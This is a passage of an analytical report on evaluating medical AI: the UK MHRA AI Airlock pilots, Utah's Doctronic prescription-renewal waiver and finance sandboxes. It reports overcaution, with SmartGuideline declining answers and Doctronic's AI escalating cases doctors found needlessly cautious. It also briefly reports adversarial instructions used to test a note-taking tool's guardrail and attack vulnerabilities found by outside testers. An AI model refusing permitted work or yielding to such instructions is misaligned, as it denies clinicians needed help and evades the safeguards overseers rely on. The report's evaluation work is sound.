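Human review protects users, but it also hides the AI's own errors, as it did in the FCA's robo-advice tests. If an AI makes a dangerous mistake in 2% of cases and reviewers catch 90% of those mistakes, users are exposed to one in 0.2% of cases. When 250 reviewed cases produce no harm, the upper bound of 1.2% applies to the AI and the reviewer together. If the reviewer catches 90% of mistakes, the AI alone could be making them in up to 12% of cases.

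*For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone who saw only the checked notes would badly underestimate the software's errors.

Human corrections can hide an AI's errors, so a trial needs to save the AI's output before anyone edits it. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 unedited drafts found six omissions and one draft that described a splint and dressing nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the invented treatment, which was the AI's most serious error, so it remained only in the least experienced physician's finished note.

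Saving the AI's recommendations recovers only part of the missing information. When a physician blocks a renewal that the AI approved, nobody finds out whether the patient would have come to harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues faced the same problem with bail, because a judge who demands cash never learns how the person would have behaved if released without it. They showed that researchers can use saved recommendations to calculate a range, but not an exact figure, for how well the algorithm would have done alone. The range can be narrow enough to be useful, and researchers couldn't calculate it without the saved recommendations.

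### What small trials do well

Small samples are good at finding common failures. A problem that affects 5% of cases has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 60 cases. Results with no failures are also more informative about common failures than rare ones. Kaur calculates that 520 tests without a failure are about 14 times as likely from a system that fails in 0.5% of cases as from one that fails in 1%. When the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely from the safer system, so it barely helps to distinguish the two.

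Live trials can also reveal workflow problems that no test on stored data would. When Penda's staff watched clinicians using AI Consult, they found that its answers often arrived too late because so many clinicians were calling the model at once. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so a warning about the prescription was of little use. Penda also ran the tool silently in the control group, logging the alerts that clinicians would have seen. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a serious alert unresolved, so clinicians who could see the alerts were often not acting on them. After Penda sped up the tool and coached its staff, the figure fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the control group.

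A trial can test the monitoring itself by planting known errors. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which 20 primary-care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. All but one physician sent at least one reply that still contained an error, according to Medical Economics. A sandbox could test its own reviewers the same way, using cases that never reach a real patient. If they catch all 60 planted errors, the rule of three puts their miss rate for errors of that kind at no more than about 5%. If they miss 12, the regulator can improve the monitoring before letting the product reach more people.

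## Tests of medical AI in the UK AI Airlock

The MHRA ran the AI Airlock's pilot from April 2024 to March 2025 and a second phase from April 2025 to March 2026. None of the Airlock's tests affected a patient's treatment. The evidence comes from expert workshops, stored data and shadow tests, and the companies that make the products ran the tests.

### How the Airlock tests a product

Each project went through four stages. During orientation, staff from the MHRA and the company studied the product and the rules that might apply to it. They then planned the tests together, setting out hypotheses and methods. While the company ran the tests, MHRA staff looked for gaps in the most relevant laws and standards, usually five to ten documents per problem. In the review stage, they turned the findings into recommendations. The MHRA chose the pilot's participants in November 2024 and testing ended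 in March 2025, so all of this had to fit into about four months.

The tests took place in three settings. In an expert workshop, which the MHRA calls a simulation, regulators, clinicians and engineers discuss a problem without needing data or a working product. A virtual test runs the software on real or synthetic data. A "real-world" test runs the software alongside clinicians but doesn't use its output in decisions about patients, which makes it a kind of shadow test. The name can mislead, because the MHRA says in its phase 2 programme report that real-world testing means using retrospective or synthetic data and is not a clinical investigation.

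### Wrong answers and missing answers

AutoMedica produced the pilot's clearest numerical results. Its product, SmartGuideline, uses a language model to answer clinicians' questions about national treatment guidelines. Language models sometimes make up plausible but false statements, known as hallucinations. SmartGuideline tries to prevent them with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up relevant passages in a database of approved guidance and the model writes its answer from them.

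In February 2025, AutoMedica gave UK doctors randomly assigned questions based on the guidelines. The doctors answered with either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o, without knowing which. Human reviewers checked every output for hallucinations and counted the times a system gave no answer or wrongly said it lacked the information.

| Test | System | Hallucinations | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | SmartGuideline | 0 of 413 | 35 of 413 (8.5%) |
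| Early prototype | ChatGPT-4o | 6 of 80 (7.5%) | 0 of 80 |
| Later version | SmartGuideline | 0 of 436 | 5 of 436 (1.1%) |
| Later version | ChatGPT-4o | 23 of 436 (5.3%) | 3 of 436 (0.7%) |

A tool can avoid false answers by declining to answer whenever a question doesn't closely match its sources. The prototype declined too often because its strict safety rules made it too sensitive to small differences in wording, and because it lacked data on medicines. The later version failed to answer far less often, and the reviewers still found no hallucinations, but it remained sensitive to phrasing. It could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs a referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria".

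AutoMedica's analysis treated a missing answer as carrying no clinical risk, since the clinician receives nothing to act on. This is reasonable if the clinician looks up the guideline, but a busy one may rely on memory instead. The definition of a missing answer also leaves out partial omissions. An answer that gives the right drug but omits who must not take it would not count as missing, and might not count as a hallucination because nothing in it is false.

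The company also scored each system's risk by multiplying the likelihood of an error by its severity. It gave SmartGuideline's hallucinations the lowest score on both scales because it had not seen any. Finding none in 436 answers suggests that hallucinations are rare, although the rate could still be as high as 0.7%. But it doesn't show that they would be harmless, because a made-up dose would be just as dangerous however rarely it appeared.

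ChatGPT-4o is also a weak comparator. OpenAI has replaced it several times since the test, so the 5.3% figure is a poor guide to what a general chatbot would do now. A hospital deciding whether to buy SmartGuideline would learn more from a comparison with clinicians who look up the guidelines in the usual way. AutoMedica did not have the time or money to make that comparison or to check whether its method works with other language models.

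It did test consistency, by asking 1,000 questions ten times each. The repeated answers were 94% and 97% alike on two measures of similarity in meaning. This suggests that the answers varied little at random, but the tool could still repeat the same mistake each time. Such measures may also give a high score to two answers that differ only in the dose.

The results from OncoFlow, another pilot participant, suggest that retrieval doesn't always eliminate hallucinations. OncoFlow's software prepares breast cancer cases for the meetings where specialists agree on treatment. The company developed and tested it on 9,000 pathology reports and 3,000 radiology reports from an NHS trust in London. The best model found the relevant passages in two sets of guidelines 92% of the time. The company still reported a hallucination rate of 3.4%, without saying how many outputs it had checked. The model also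 tended to overgeneralise where the guidelines had gaps. Only one of the 16 clinicians surveyed was comfortable accepting a recommendation without the reasoning behind it.

### When one language model marks another's work

Philips was developing AutoImpression, which drafts the "impression", the short conclusion of a radiology report. To test such software on a wider range of conditions, the company had a language model write 4,000 synthetic reports based on real ones from a US hospital. People could not check that many, so Philips used a language model to score each impression from 0 to 10 for accuracy, clarity, completeness and "groundedness", meaning how well the report supported it.

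The MHRA warned that this method is circular. Two models trained on similar text may have the same blind spots, so a high score, like a high concordance rate, may show only that the models agree.

Philips asked two radiologists to review the judge's scores for 70 impressions. Together they accepted 84% of its scores for clarity and 75% for accuracy, but only 65% for completeness. The judge tended to score generously, and it gave higher scores to impressions that included recommendations, even inappropriate ones such as advice to operate, which radiologists would not usually give. The radiologists' own ratings were also an unreliable standard. When they separately rated 20 pairs of real and synthetic reports, their scores showed no significant correlation, except on one question where they tended to disagree.

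Planted errors avoid this circularity because the tester knows the right answer in advance. Philips made 100 altered versions of real reports and 100 of synthetic ones, with errors such as swapping left and right. The MHRA's report doesn't give a figure for how many of them the judge caught. It says only that the judge's methods need refining to better identify clinically significant errors.

According to the MHRA, the US hospital reports used for testing had also been part of the training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model Philips used. It is good practice to keep training and test data separate, because a model may do well on familiar text and worse on new text. Philips also ran out of time to assess the clinical accuracy of AutoImpression itself. The project therefore provides little evidence that AutoImpression's drafts are safe, though it is useful to anyone designing a test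 of this kind of software.

### Signs of over-reliance

Newton's Tree tested a monitoring dashboard, FAMOS, instead of a diagnostic product. FAMOS tracks the quality of the images that go into an AI system, its results and how often staff agree with them. The company tried it with chest X-ray software from two other firms at NHS sites in Leeds and Glasgow. It planned to include nearly 3,000 patients, but the pilot's results are interim and cover 180 reports.

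Four people read X-rays at each site. In Glasgow, the readers agreed with the AI more over time, while in Leeds their agreement stayed about the same. The MHRA's summary says the pilot identified a pattern of over-reliance at one hospital. The case study has more cautious wording, that the trend "may suggest a susceptibility to automation bias", the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough thought.

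The cautious wording fits the evidence better, because agreement would also rise if readers were learning from software that was usually right. To tell the two explanations apart, Newton's Tree would need to show that the Glasgow readers had begun to accept the AI's mistakes. The interim results don't include this evidence.

The cause is also uncertain. All four Glasgow readers were trainees who worked irregular hours, including night shifts. In Leeds, three of the four readers were radiographers with more than ten years' experience, and all four worked office hours. Inexperience and tiredness could each explain the difference, and according to the case study, a single reader may account for most of it.

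Even so, the dashboard showed a change in human behaviour that the AI's accuracy figures would not have shown. Nobody yet has a good method for deciding how much agreement should trigger an investigation. Experts at the phase 2 workshops expected users to check less carefully as they came to trust a product, and suggested tracking how long users spend on each review and how much they edit. The MHRA concluded that human oversight can weaken over a product's life and that companies should monitor it like any other safeguard.

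### Clinical notes in the second phase

The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) states that the regulator advised on hypotheses and methods, while the participants carried out all the virtual and real-world testing and the analysis.

TORTUS AI's test had the most realistic setting. Its product, TORTUS, listens to consultations and drafts clinical notes, which the clinician must check before saving. The company tested two safeguards. The Shell compares a draft with the transcript and removes or rewrites unsupported statements. The Context Guardrail screens any extra instructions the clinician types for ones that could push the software beyond note-taking.

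TORTUS AI ran both safeguards on 100 simulated consultations, adding typed instructions designed to cause trouble. It also ran them in the background on 580 real consultations, without changing the notes that clinicians saw. A language model checked the notes for unsupported statements that could influence a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. The table shows the share of notes with at least one such statement.

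| Safeguards switched on | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The guardrail reduced the problem in the simulations, but the company's statistical analysis found no significant effect on real consultations. Clinicians typed in extra text in only 15% of those consultations, and they rarely tried to make the software do something it shouldn't. A company relying on the simulations alone would have overestimated how much the guardrail improves everyday notes. The guardrail may still be worth having in case someone misuses the software.

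TORTUS appears much safer when measured by passage than by note. With both safeguards on, the transcript or the clinician's typed text supported 98.9% of the passages in real notes, but one note in five contained a flagged statement. Both figures can be true because a note contains many passages. If a note has 20, and each has an independent 1.1% chance of being unsupported, the chance of at least one unsupported passage is 1 − 0.989^20, or about 20%.

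The judge applied a broad standard for clinical influence. For example, it flagged safety advice that the clinician had not given and a made-up statement that a patient had never been exposed to asbestos. The share of text it flagged was almost the same as the share that was unsupported, so it apparently treated nearly every unsupported statement as one that might matter. The 20% is therefore better read as the share of notes containing something made up than as the share containing a dangerous error.

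The background test also protected privacy by not storing the consultations or showing them to staff, which made it hard for clinicians to check the judge's decisions. NHS England, which tested a tool for summarising hospital records, concluded that a language model's judgement is not enough on its own to assure safety.

The company reported only unsupported statements, although it had originally planned to study omissions too. This is a serious gap because the Shell works partly by deleting text. If it sometimes deletes something true, the note will score better, but the next doctor will learn less from it. AutoMedica's prototype had shown how a tool can gain accuracy by providing less information.

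The testing also did not compare TORTUS's notes with notes that clinicians had written themselves, which would have shown whether TORTUS adds errors to medical records or reduces them. Some experts advising the Airlock wanted fewer than one error in 100 from automated transcription, but clinicians admitted that they could not guarantee this in their own notes.

### Cancer slides in the second phase

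Panakeia had the strongest evidence of diagnostic accuracy. Its software examines routine microscope images of bowel cancer and predicts whether the tumour has mismatch repair deficiency, a fault in DNA repair that affects the choice of treatment and usually takes an extra laboratory test to detect. The company ran the software on 2,636 slides from 791 patients at a hospital in Leeds, and the person running it did not know the laboratory results.

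The software gave a definite answer for 80% of the slides and classified the rest as indeterminate. Panakeia published percentages from which readers can work out the number of slides in each group.

| | Laboratory found deficiency | Laboratory found none |
|---|---|---|
| **AI predicted deficiency** | 274 | 113 |
| **AI predicted none** | 6 | 1,716 |

The software found 274 of the 280 slides with the deficiency, a sensitivity of 97.9%. When it predicted no deficiency, it was right 99.65% of the time. Its positive results were much less reliable, since 113 of the 387 were false alarms. A hospital could therefore be more confident using the software to rule out the deficiency than starting treatment based on a positive result.

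The MHRA's case study report gives the sensitivity a 95% range of 95.4% to 99.2%. That range treats every slide as independent, although each patient contributed more than three slides on average. About 12% of the cases had the deficiency. If that proportion held for patients as well as slides, the 280 slides came from no more than about 95 people, and the real uncertainty is wider than the published range. All the patients also came from one hospital, and other laboratories may stain and scan their slides differently.

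The indeterminate results are a smaller safety problem than SmartGuideline's missing answers, because the laboratory can do its usual test instead. But they make the software less useful, so Panakeia was right to report them alongside its accuracy. In a separate comparison, an update raised the share of definite answers from 54% to 81% while sensitivity stayed at about 96%, so reporting accuracy alone would have hidden most of the improvement.

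Some of the numbers from the workshop-only projects were material for discussion rather than Airlock test results. In one exercise, the organisers described Octopath, another tool for reading cancer slides, as finding 32% more dividing cells than pathologists do. They used the figure to ask how a regulator should assess an AI that detects more than the people it is compared with.

### What the regulator checked and what the evaluators studied

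The MHRA's Airlock team did not inspect the pilot's test data or review the products' technical files, so it could not easily catch mistakes in the companies' results. It also could not tell whether the data would count as proper clinical evidence under medical device law. Readers therefore have to trust each company's choice of cases and scoring.

The results could still be right, and several are unflattering to the companies that reported them. But small errors got through. Panakeia's case study gives one accuracy figure for an earlier version of its software as 95.58%, with a 95% range of 95.84% to 99.53%. The accuracy figure is below the bottom of its own range, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

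Researchers at the University of Nottingham, led by Carl Macrae, evaluated the pilot programme. They attended meetings and workshops, read documents and held 29 interview sessions with 25 people. They asked about participants' motives, how well everyone worked together, what the programme produced and how the MHRA managed it. They did not rerun any tests or judge whether any product was safe.

Besides the tight schedule, the evaluators described a tension between helping companies and staying independent of them. They gave the Airlock team feedback throughout the pilot to help it improve. This is a sensible way to develop a new programme, but it is quite different from an audit.

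The research agency Woodnewton evaluated phase 2, again looking at the programme. According to the MHRA, participants were very satisfied with how it was run, though some found the workshops too theoretical. They most consistently asked for the work to produce clearer regulatory guidance. The Airlock's technical experts thought testing should last six to 12 months, compared with about five in phase 2.

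### Which questions the Airlock answered

The Airlock made the most progress on whether the rules fit the products. The pilot led to 40 recommendations and phase 2 to another 31. The workshops suited this work well, as Numan's case shows. Numan offers an AI health coach to people on its weight-loss programme and wanted to know when the coach would count as a medical device. Workshop participants gave some weight to disclaimers and wording when they discussed the question in general terms. After seeing concrete versions of the coach, they cared much more about what it did, and they became most concerned when it interpreted a person's blood tests.

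Even here, the Airlock identified more gaps than it resolved. Participants could not agree on exactly when explaining a blood test becomes medical interpretation. TORTUS AI set no threshold for when made-up statements should move a note-taking tool into a stricter device class.

The Airlock tests only partly showed whether the products performed acceptably, and only for particular versions and data. There is good evidence of how Panakeia's product performed on one hospital's slides, and that AutoMedica's tool rarely makes things up when answering guideline questions. Neither company tested whether patients fared better or worse.

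The Airlock did not show whether any of the products would be safe in wide use. The test of TORTUS came closest, because the product was already in use across the health service and the test used real consultations from many specialties. But the test scored draft notes before clinicians had corrected them, so it did not measure how many made-up statements stayed in patients' records or whether any changed a patient's care.

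## AI prescription renewals under a legal waiver in Utah

Unlike the Airlock's tests, a pilot in Utah affects patients' treatment. Since January 2026, software from Doctronic, which offers a free health chatbot and paid video visits with doctors, has processed prescription renewals for people in the state. Utah agreed not to enforce some of the licensing rules that would otherwise have prevented this. Doctors check every renewal at first, and the plan is for them to check fewer later.

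The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the AI office) supervises the pilot. Utah's legislature created the office in 2024 and allowed it to waive rules temporarily for companies testing AI in any industry.

### From request to renewal

*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* is the contract for Utah's pilot, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. It sets out how the system should handle a request.

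Suppose a patient needs more lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. The patient opens a Doctronic account and proves their identity, which involves selfies and photo ID, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Doctronic must tell the patient they are dealing with AI and explain how to complain to the state. The patient then photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the drug and dose and checks the name. If any of this fails, the patient gets a technical support email address instead of a renewal.

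Next, the software looks up the patient in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over the case. Otherwise, the chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has new symptoms, side effects or allergies. It also asks about other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.

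If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends the prescription to a pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. In the first phase, a doctor has to approve the prescription before the system sends it. The system escalates complicated or contradictory cases to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer a renewal back to Doctronic's doctors.

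The system's main weakness is that it relies heavily on what patients know about their own health. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not reliably their test results or diagnoses. Someone whose kidneys have deteriorated without symptoms may answer every question honestly and still get a renewal that a doctor with the full record would have refused.

### What Utah waived and what it excluded

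Utah's Division of Professional Licensing promised not to act against Doctronic for letting unlicensed software authorise renewals. It gave similar protection to doctors who are named as the prescriber on those renewals without dealing with the patient. The contract also exempts the AI from some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep a medical record and give the patient access to it.

Privacy law and federal law still apply, and patients can still sue. The contract states that the relief is not an endorsement, and Doctronic needs the AI office's permission to mention the agreement in advertising. These terms are a sensible precaution against the "riskwashing" that critics of sandboxes fear.

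The AI can renew only drugs on an approved list of about 190, which includes birth control and treatments for diabetes, depression and high blood pressure. It may not issue new prescriptions, change doses or renew controlled drugs. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company had left all injectable drugs off the list for safety, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

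### Three phases without a pass mark

The contract reduces doctors' involvement in three phases and names benchmarks for each.

| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors | Benchmarks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests the AI approves; agreement between AI and doctors; successful transmission to pharmacies |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor |
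| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases | Patient satisfaction; time taken |

None of these benchmarks has a pass mark. The contract doesn't set an agreement rate that would allow the pilot to enter phase two, or one that would stop it. Read literally, the contract lets the pilot move to the next phase once enough patients have gone through the current one. State officials later said that Doctronic must first demonstrate "consistent safety," but they did not define the term.

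The benchmarks also measure how smoothly the service runs more than whether patients stay well. A system could raise its approval rate by being less careful. Doctronic has to report any bad outcome it becomes aware of, but the contract doesn't require it to follow up with patients after a renewal. The contract does provide for a yearly review of clinical outcomes in phase three. Since it lasts only 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, that review may come very late or not at all.

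Axios reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but the contract specifies the first 250 patients in total. The approved list has at least nine classes, so Axios's version would require at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions. If the contract's 250 patients were spread evenly, each class would have only about 28, too few to rule out even fairly common failures.

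Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic would check 10% of cases in phase two. The contract, which is the better authority, requires doctors to check every case in phase two and sets 10% as the top of the range for phase three. If each of the 1,000 patients had one renewal, a 10% sample would cover 100 renewals, and finding no failures would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3%, compared with 0.3% if doctors checked all 1,000. The AI office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the practice may have changed, but the state's description of phase two in April 2026 still matched the contract.

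### The evidence before launch

Utah approved the pilot without data on renewals. Doctronic's proposal relied on a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the AI's first diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Officials said the study helped them decide to approve the pilot, according to Medical Economics (2026). Company scientists wrote the study, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that nobody had independently reviewed it.

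Even if the figures are right, they measure performance in urgent care, which is a different task from renewing prescriptions. An urgent-care doctor has to work out what is behind a new complaint. In a renewal, the diagnosis already exists, and the difficulty is noticing that something has changed since a doctor last saw the patient. A critic interviewed by the Inquirer said Utah should have demanded data on renewals before launch. Doctronic could have produced some without a waiver by running a shadow test on renewal requests that clinics were already handling.

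### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The table shows the percentages as cases per 100 requests, rounded to whole numbers.

| What the AI did | What the doctors decided | Cases per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | First doctor wanted more information, second accepted the renewal | 4 |
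| Recommended renewal | Neither doctor accepted the renewal | 2 |
| Escalated | Doctor thought this was appropriate | 19 |
| Escalated | Doctor thought this was overly cautious | 9 |

The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, and at least one of two doctors agreed with 97%. Doctors judged 69% of the escalations appropriate.

Fierce Healthcare called the sample small, but neither its account of the state's data sheet nor ACDIS's gives the number of cases. Without that number, nobody can work out how uncertain the percentages are. Two months later the pilot was still in phase one, so if the contract's limit held, the data cover at most 250 patients. Some of those patients probably made several requests, since Pavelle said many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If the sheet covered 250 requests, the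 AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, and about five of those would have satisfied neither doctor. The true share of such renewals could then be nearly 6%, even before allowing for repeat requests.

The 97% figure also includes reviews by a second doctor, who looked at a renewal only when the first had asked for more information, so the second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Nobody reported a second check of the 66 renewals that the first doctor had approved, and another doctor might have questioned some of them. The 91% figure is a fairer measure of ordinary agreement.

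Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The published figures don't establish how often doctors agree in general, because they show only how second doctors responded to disputed cases, which are harder than average. In those cases, the second doctors sided with the AI about two-thirds of the time. General agreement could be measured by having two doctors independently review a random sample of requests.

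All the reviewers were physicians who worked for Doctronic. Though they may have been conscientious, their employer wants to reach the next phase, and they relied on the AI for their information.

The figures support the modest conclusion that doctors would accept most of the AI's decisions, and that when it disagreed with doctors, it was often because it was too cautious. A system that regularly approved obviously unsuitable renewals would probably have produced worse numbers, even with friendly reviewers. In a status update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the AI's disagreements with doctors as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. The update also said that outside testers had found vulnerabilities to deliberate attacks.

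The system may become less cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If the system approved every case that doctors thought it had escalated unnecessarily, about nine more patients in every 100 would get a renewal without waiting for a doctor. Those cases are probably also the closest decisions, so the agreement rate from the first five months would not measure how well the new version handled them.

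### Benefits and later harm

The AI office acknowledged in its status update that it had no robust evidence of benefit. It had put off most measurements until later phases, after checking safety. At the time of the update, it had anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and more thorough medical histories.

Checking safety first is reasonable, but it makes the overall decision harder, because whether a small risk is worth taking depends on how much patients benefit. Pavelle and the AI office both cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, but that estimate covers every reason for missing doses, including cost and side effects. Judging the pilot's benefit would require knowing how many of its users would otherwise have gone without their drugs, and for how long. Someone who could have got the same renewal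 from their usual clinic the next day gains convenience but probably little health benefit.

The published figures don't cover what happens to patients after their renewal. If a drug slowly damages someone's kidneys or stops controlling their blood pressure, the harm may appear months later at a hospital where no one knows about the pilot. A useful study would compare hospital visits, missed doses and overdue blood tests between Doctronic's users and similar patients who renewed in the usual way. That comparison would need care, because the AI office has admitted that it doesn't know how people who choose the service differ from other patients.

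### The medical board's call for suspension

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly recommended suspending the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. Its members, most of them doctors, complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because each renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works. They warned that without this review, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Public Citizen made a similar argument in a letter to the AI office the following month.

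State officials refused the next day. They replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a licensed doctor was still approving every renewal. They invited the board to review the pilot's data and help assess future proposals. They also noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and objected that the board should have agreed on it in a public meeting.

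The reply addresses the immediate danger fairly well, because suspending the pilot would protect few patients if a competent doctor checks every renewal. But it doesn't address the board's broader objection about what happens when the doctor no longer checks first. Officials described the pilot as "already operating safely at the standard of care", but if that was true, it was true of the AI and the doctor together.

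The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) gave a better answer in a memo of 6 May, which compared the pilot with how renewals work in practice. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, and telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. It would be unfair to hold the AI to a standard that ordinary practice often fails to meet.

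The office also explained why the comparison is imperfect. Pharmacists usually speak to patients in person, and emergency doctors can examine them. A patient's full record matters most in long-term illness, which is the pilot's main subject. The office conceded that there is little precise data on how carefully clinics review renewals. The board may therefore be describing good practice while the AI office is describing typical practice, and no one has yet compared Doctronic with either.

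### What changed after the dispute

Under the most important change, Doctronic must recommend on a patient's first or second visit that it obtain their medical records or that they have a free video appointment. If the patient declines, Doctronic must record the reason, but the patient can still get the renewal. The AI office considered requiring one of these steps before any renewal, but rejected the idea because it might exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

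The office gave two safety reasons for thinking the softer rule was enough, and neither is very convincing. The first was that a doctor reviews every renewal in phase one, but that protection ends with phase one. The second was that the approved list already left out the drugs for which records matter most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list included apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots, and chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug. The same memo called for current laboratory results before the AI could renew the first two, and for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone. For these three drugs, the memo comes close to the strict rule the office had rejected.

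The office also recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. The slides for the medical board show that one drug was removed from Doctronic's list, presumably this one. Flecainide had passed the expert review before launch, but the office reconsidered it after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticised the list. The pilot's most concrete safety improvement therefore came from doctors and pharmacists reading the drug list, which they could have done before any patient used the system.

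Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company could not be held liable for malpractice and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. These terms were hard to reconcile with a contract that preserved patients' right to sue, and with the malpractice insurance the company had bought for its AI. The AI office also asked Doctronic to drop the disclaimer and stop applying the cap to renewals.

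The state also began an independent evaluation to check the data that Doctronic reports. This addresses the problem of company doctors assessing their own company's product. The slides include no findings from the evaluation, and by early December 2026 there was no sign of published results.

### The pilot in late 2026

Fierce Healthcare's report, the latest on the pilot's progress, put it in phase one seven months after it began. The number of patients hasn't been published, so outsiders can't tell whether progress was slow because few people used the service or because the state wasn't yet satisfied. The published results contain no evidence about renewals issued before a doctor saw them. The contract's first 12 months ended in October 2026, so the pilot could continue only with the extension.

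Utah also approved other pilots, the first with Legion Health, which uses AI to renew psychiatric drugs for stable patients. The Utah Department of Commerce lists narrower limits than Doctronic's, excluding antipsychotics and all controlled drugs, including benzodiazepines. The system must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, or pregnancy, and doctors review its first 250 requests. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* quotes the health-law professor Michelle Mello, who considered most of Doctronic's drugs low-risk but warned that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to a much larger role than anyone had planned.

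In October the state announced three more pilots. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic-floor exercise plans for women. Neither had begun by 8 October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). In the third, Nolla Health's AI issues first prescriptions for acne, which Doctronic's contract doesn't cover. It prescribes only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, and only for adults whose acne is not severe. It uses photographs of the face and a questionnaire to choose from a set of approved treatments. A wrong choice will usually do less harm than wrongly renewing a blood thinner, so issuing a first prescription isn't always riskier than renewing one.

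Nolla's plan also fixes some of the faults in Doctronic's. According to the company's own description, quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two doctors will independently review each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions, which should reveal how often doctors disagree. To reach the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. ASCO AI in Oncology mentions only one reviewing doctor, and the two accounts differ on how often doctors will review the next 500 patients' prescriptions.

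Having pass marks is an improvement, though these are not hard to meet. Nolla says clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its recommendations. If none of the 100 patients in the first stage had a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be 3%.

The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She also asked whether Nolla's product is a medical device that needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration. The Philadelphia Inquirer described the agency's approach to such AI as hands-off.

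Utah expanded its programme before it had the evidence that the first pilot was supposed to provide. It approved Legion while Doctronic's pilot was still at an early stage, and the October pilots came before any published results from the outside evaluation or from renewals without prior review. The AI office has also asked the medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals.

There is a case for approving new pilots before seeing results from earlier ones, since each product needs its own test anyway. Doctors also check the early decisions in the Legion and Nolla pilots, so the added risk to the first patients is small. Nolla's pass marks may also mean that the state has learned from the gaps in Doctronic's contract. But all the prescribing pilots rely on the assumption that doctors can safely move from checking every prescription in advance to checking a sample afterwards. Doctronic's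 second phase was the first chance to test that assumption, and Utah has approved several more products that depend on it without publishing any results.

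## Live tests and waivers in finance

Financial regulators have run live tests and offered regulatory relief for about a decade, long enough for researchers to study the results. The best evidence on the original UK sandbox is about what it did for companies. A US lending case shows that a regulator can collect results for years and still miss an important one.

### Funding after the UK sandbox

In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, the Bank for International Settlements study that Allen discusses, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) asked whether joining the FCA's sandbox helped financial technology firms raise money. According to the 2020 working-paper version, they collected data on the capital that UK fintechs raised between 2014 and 2019, covering sandbox firms and a large group of comparable firms that had not joined.

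After entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital, and their chance of raising any rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and to file patents.

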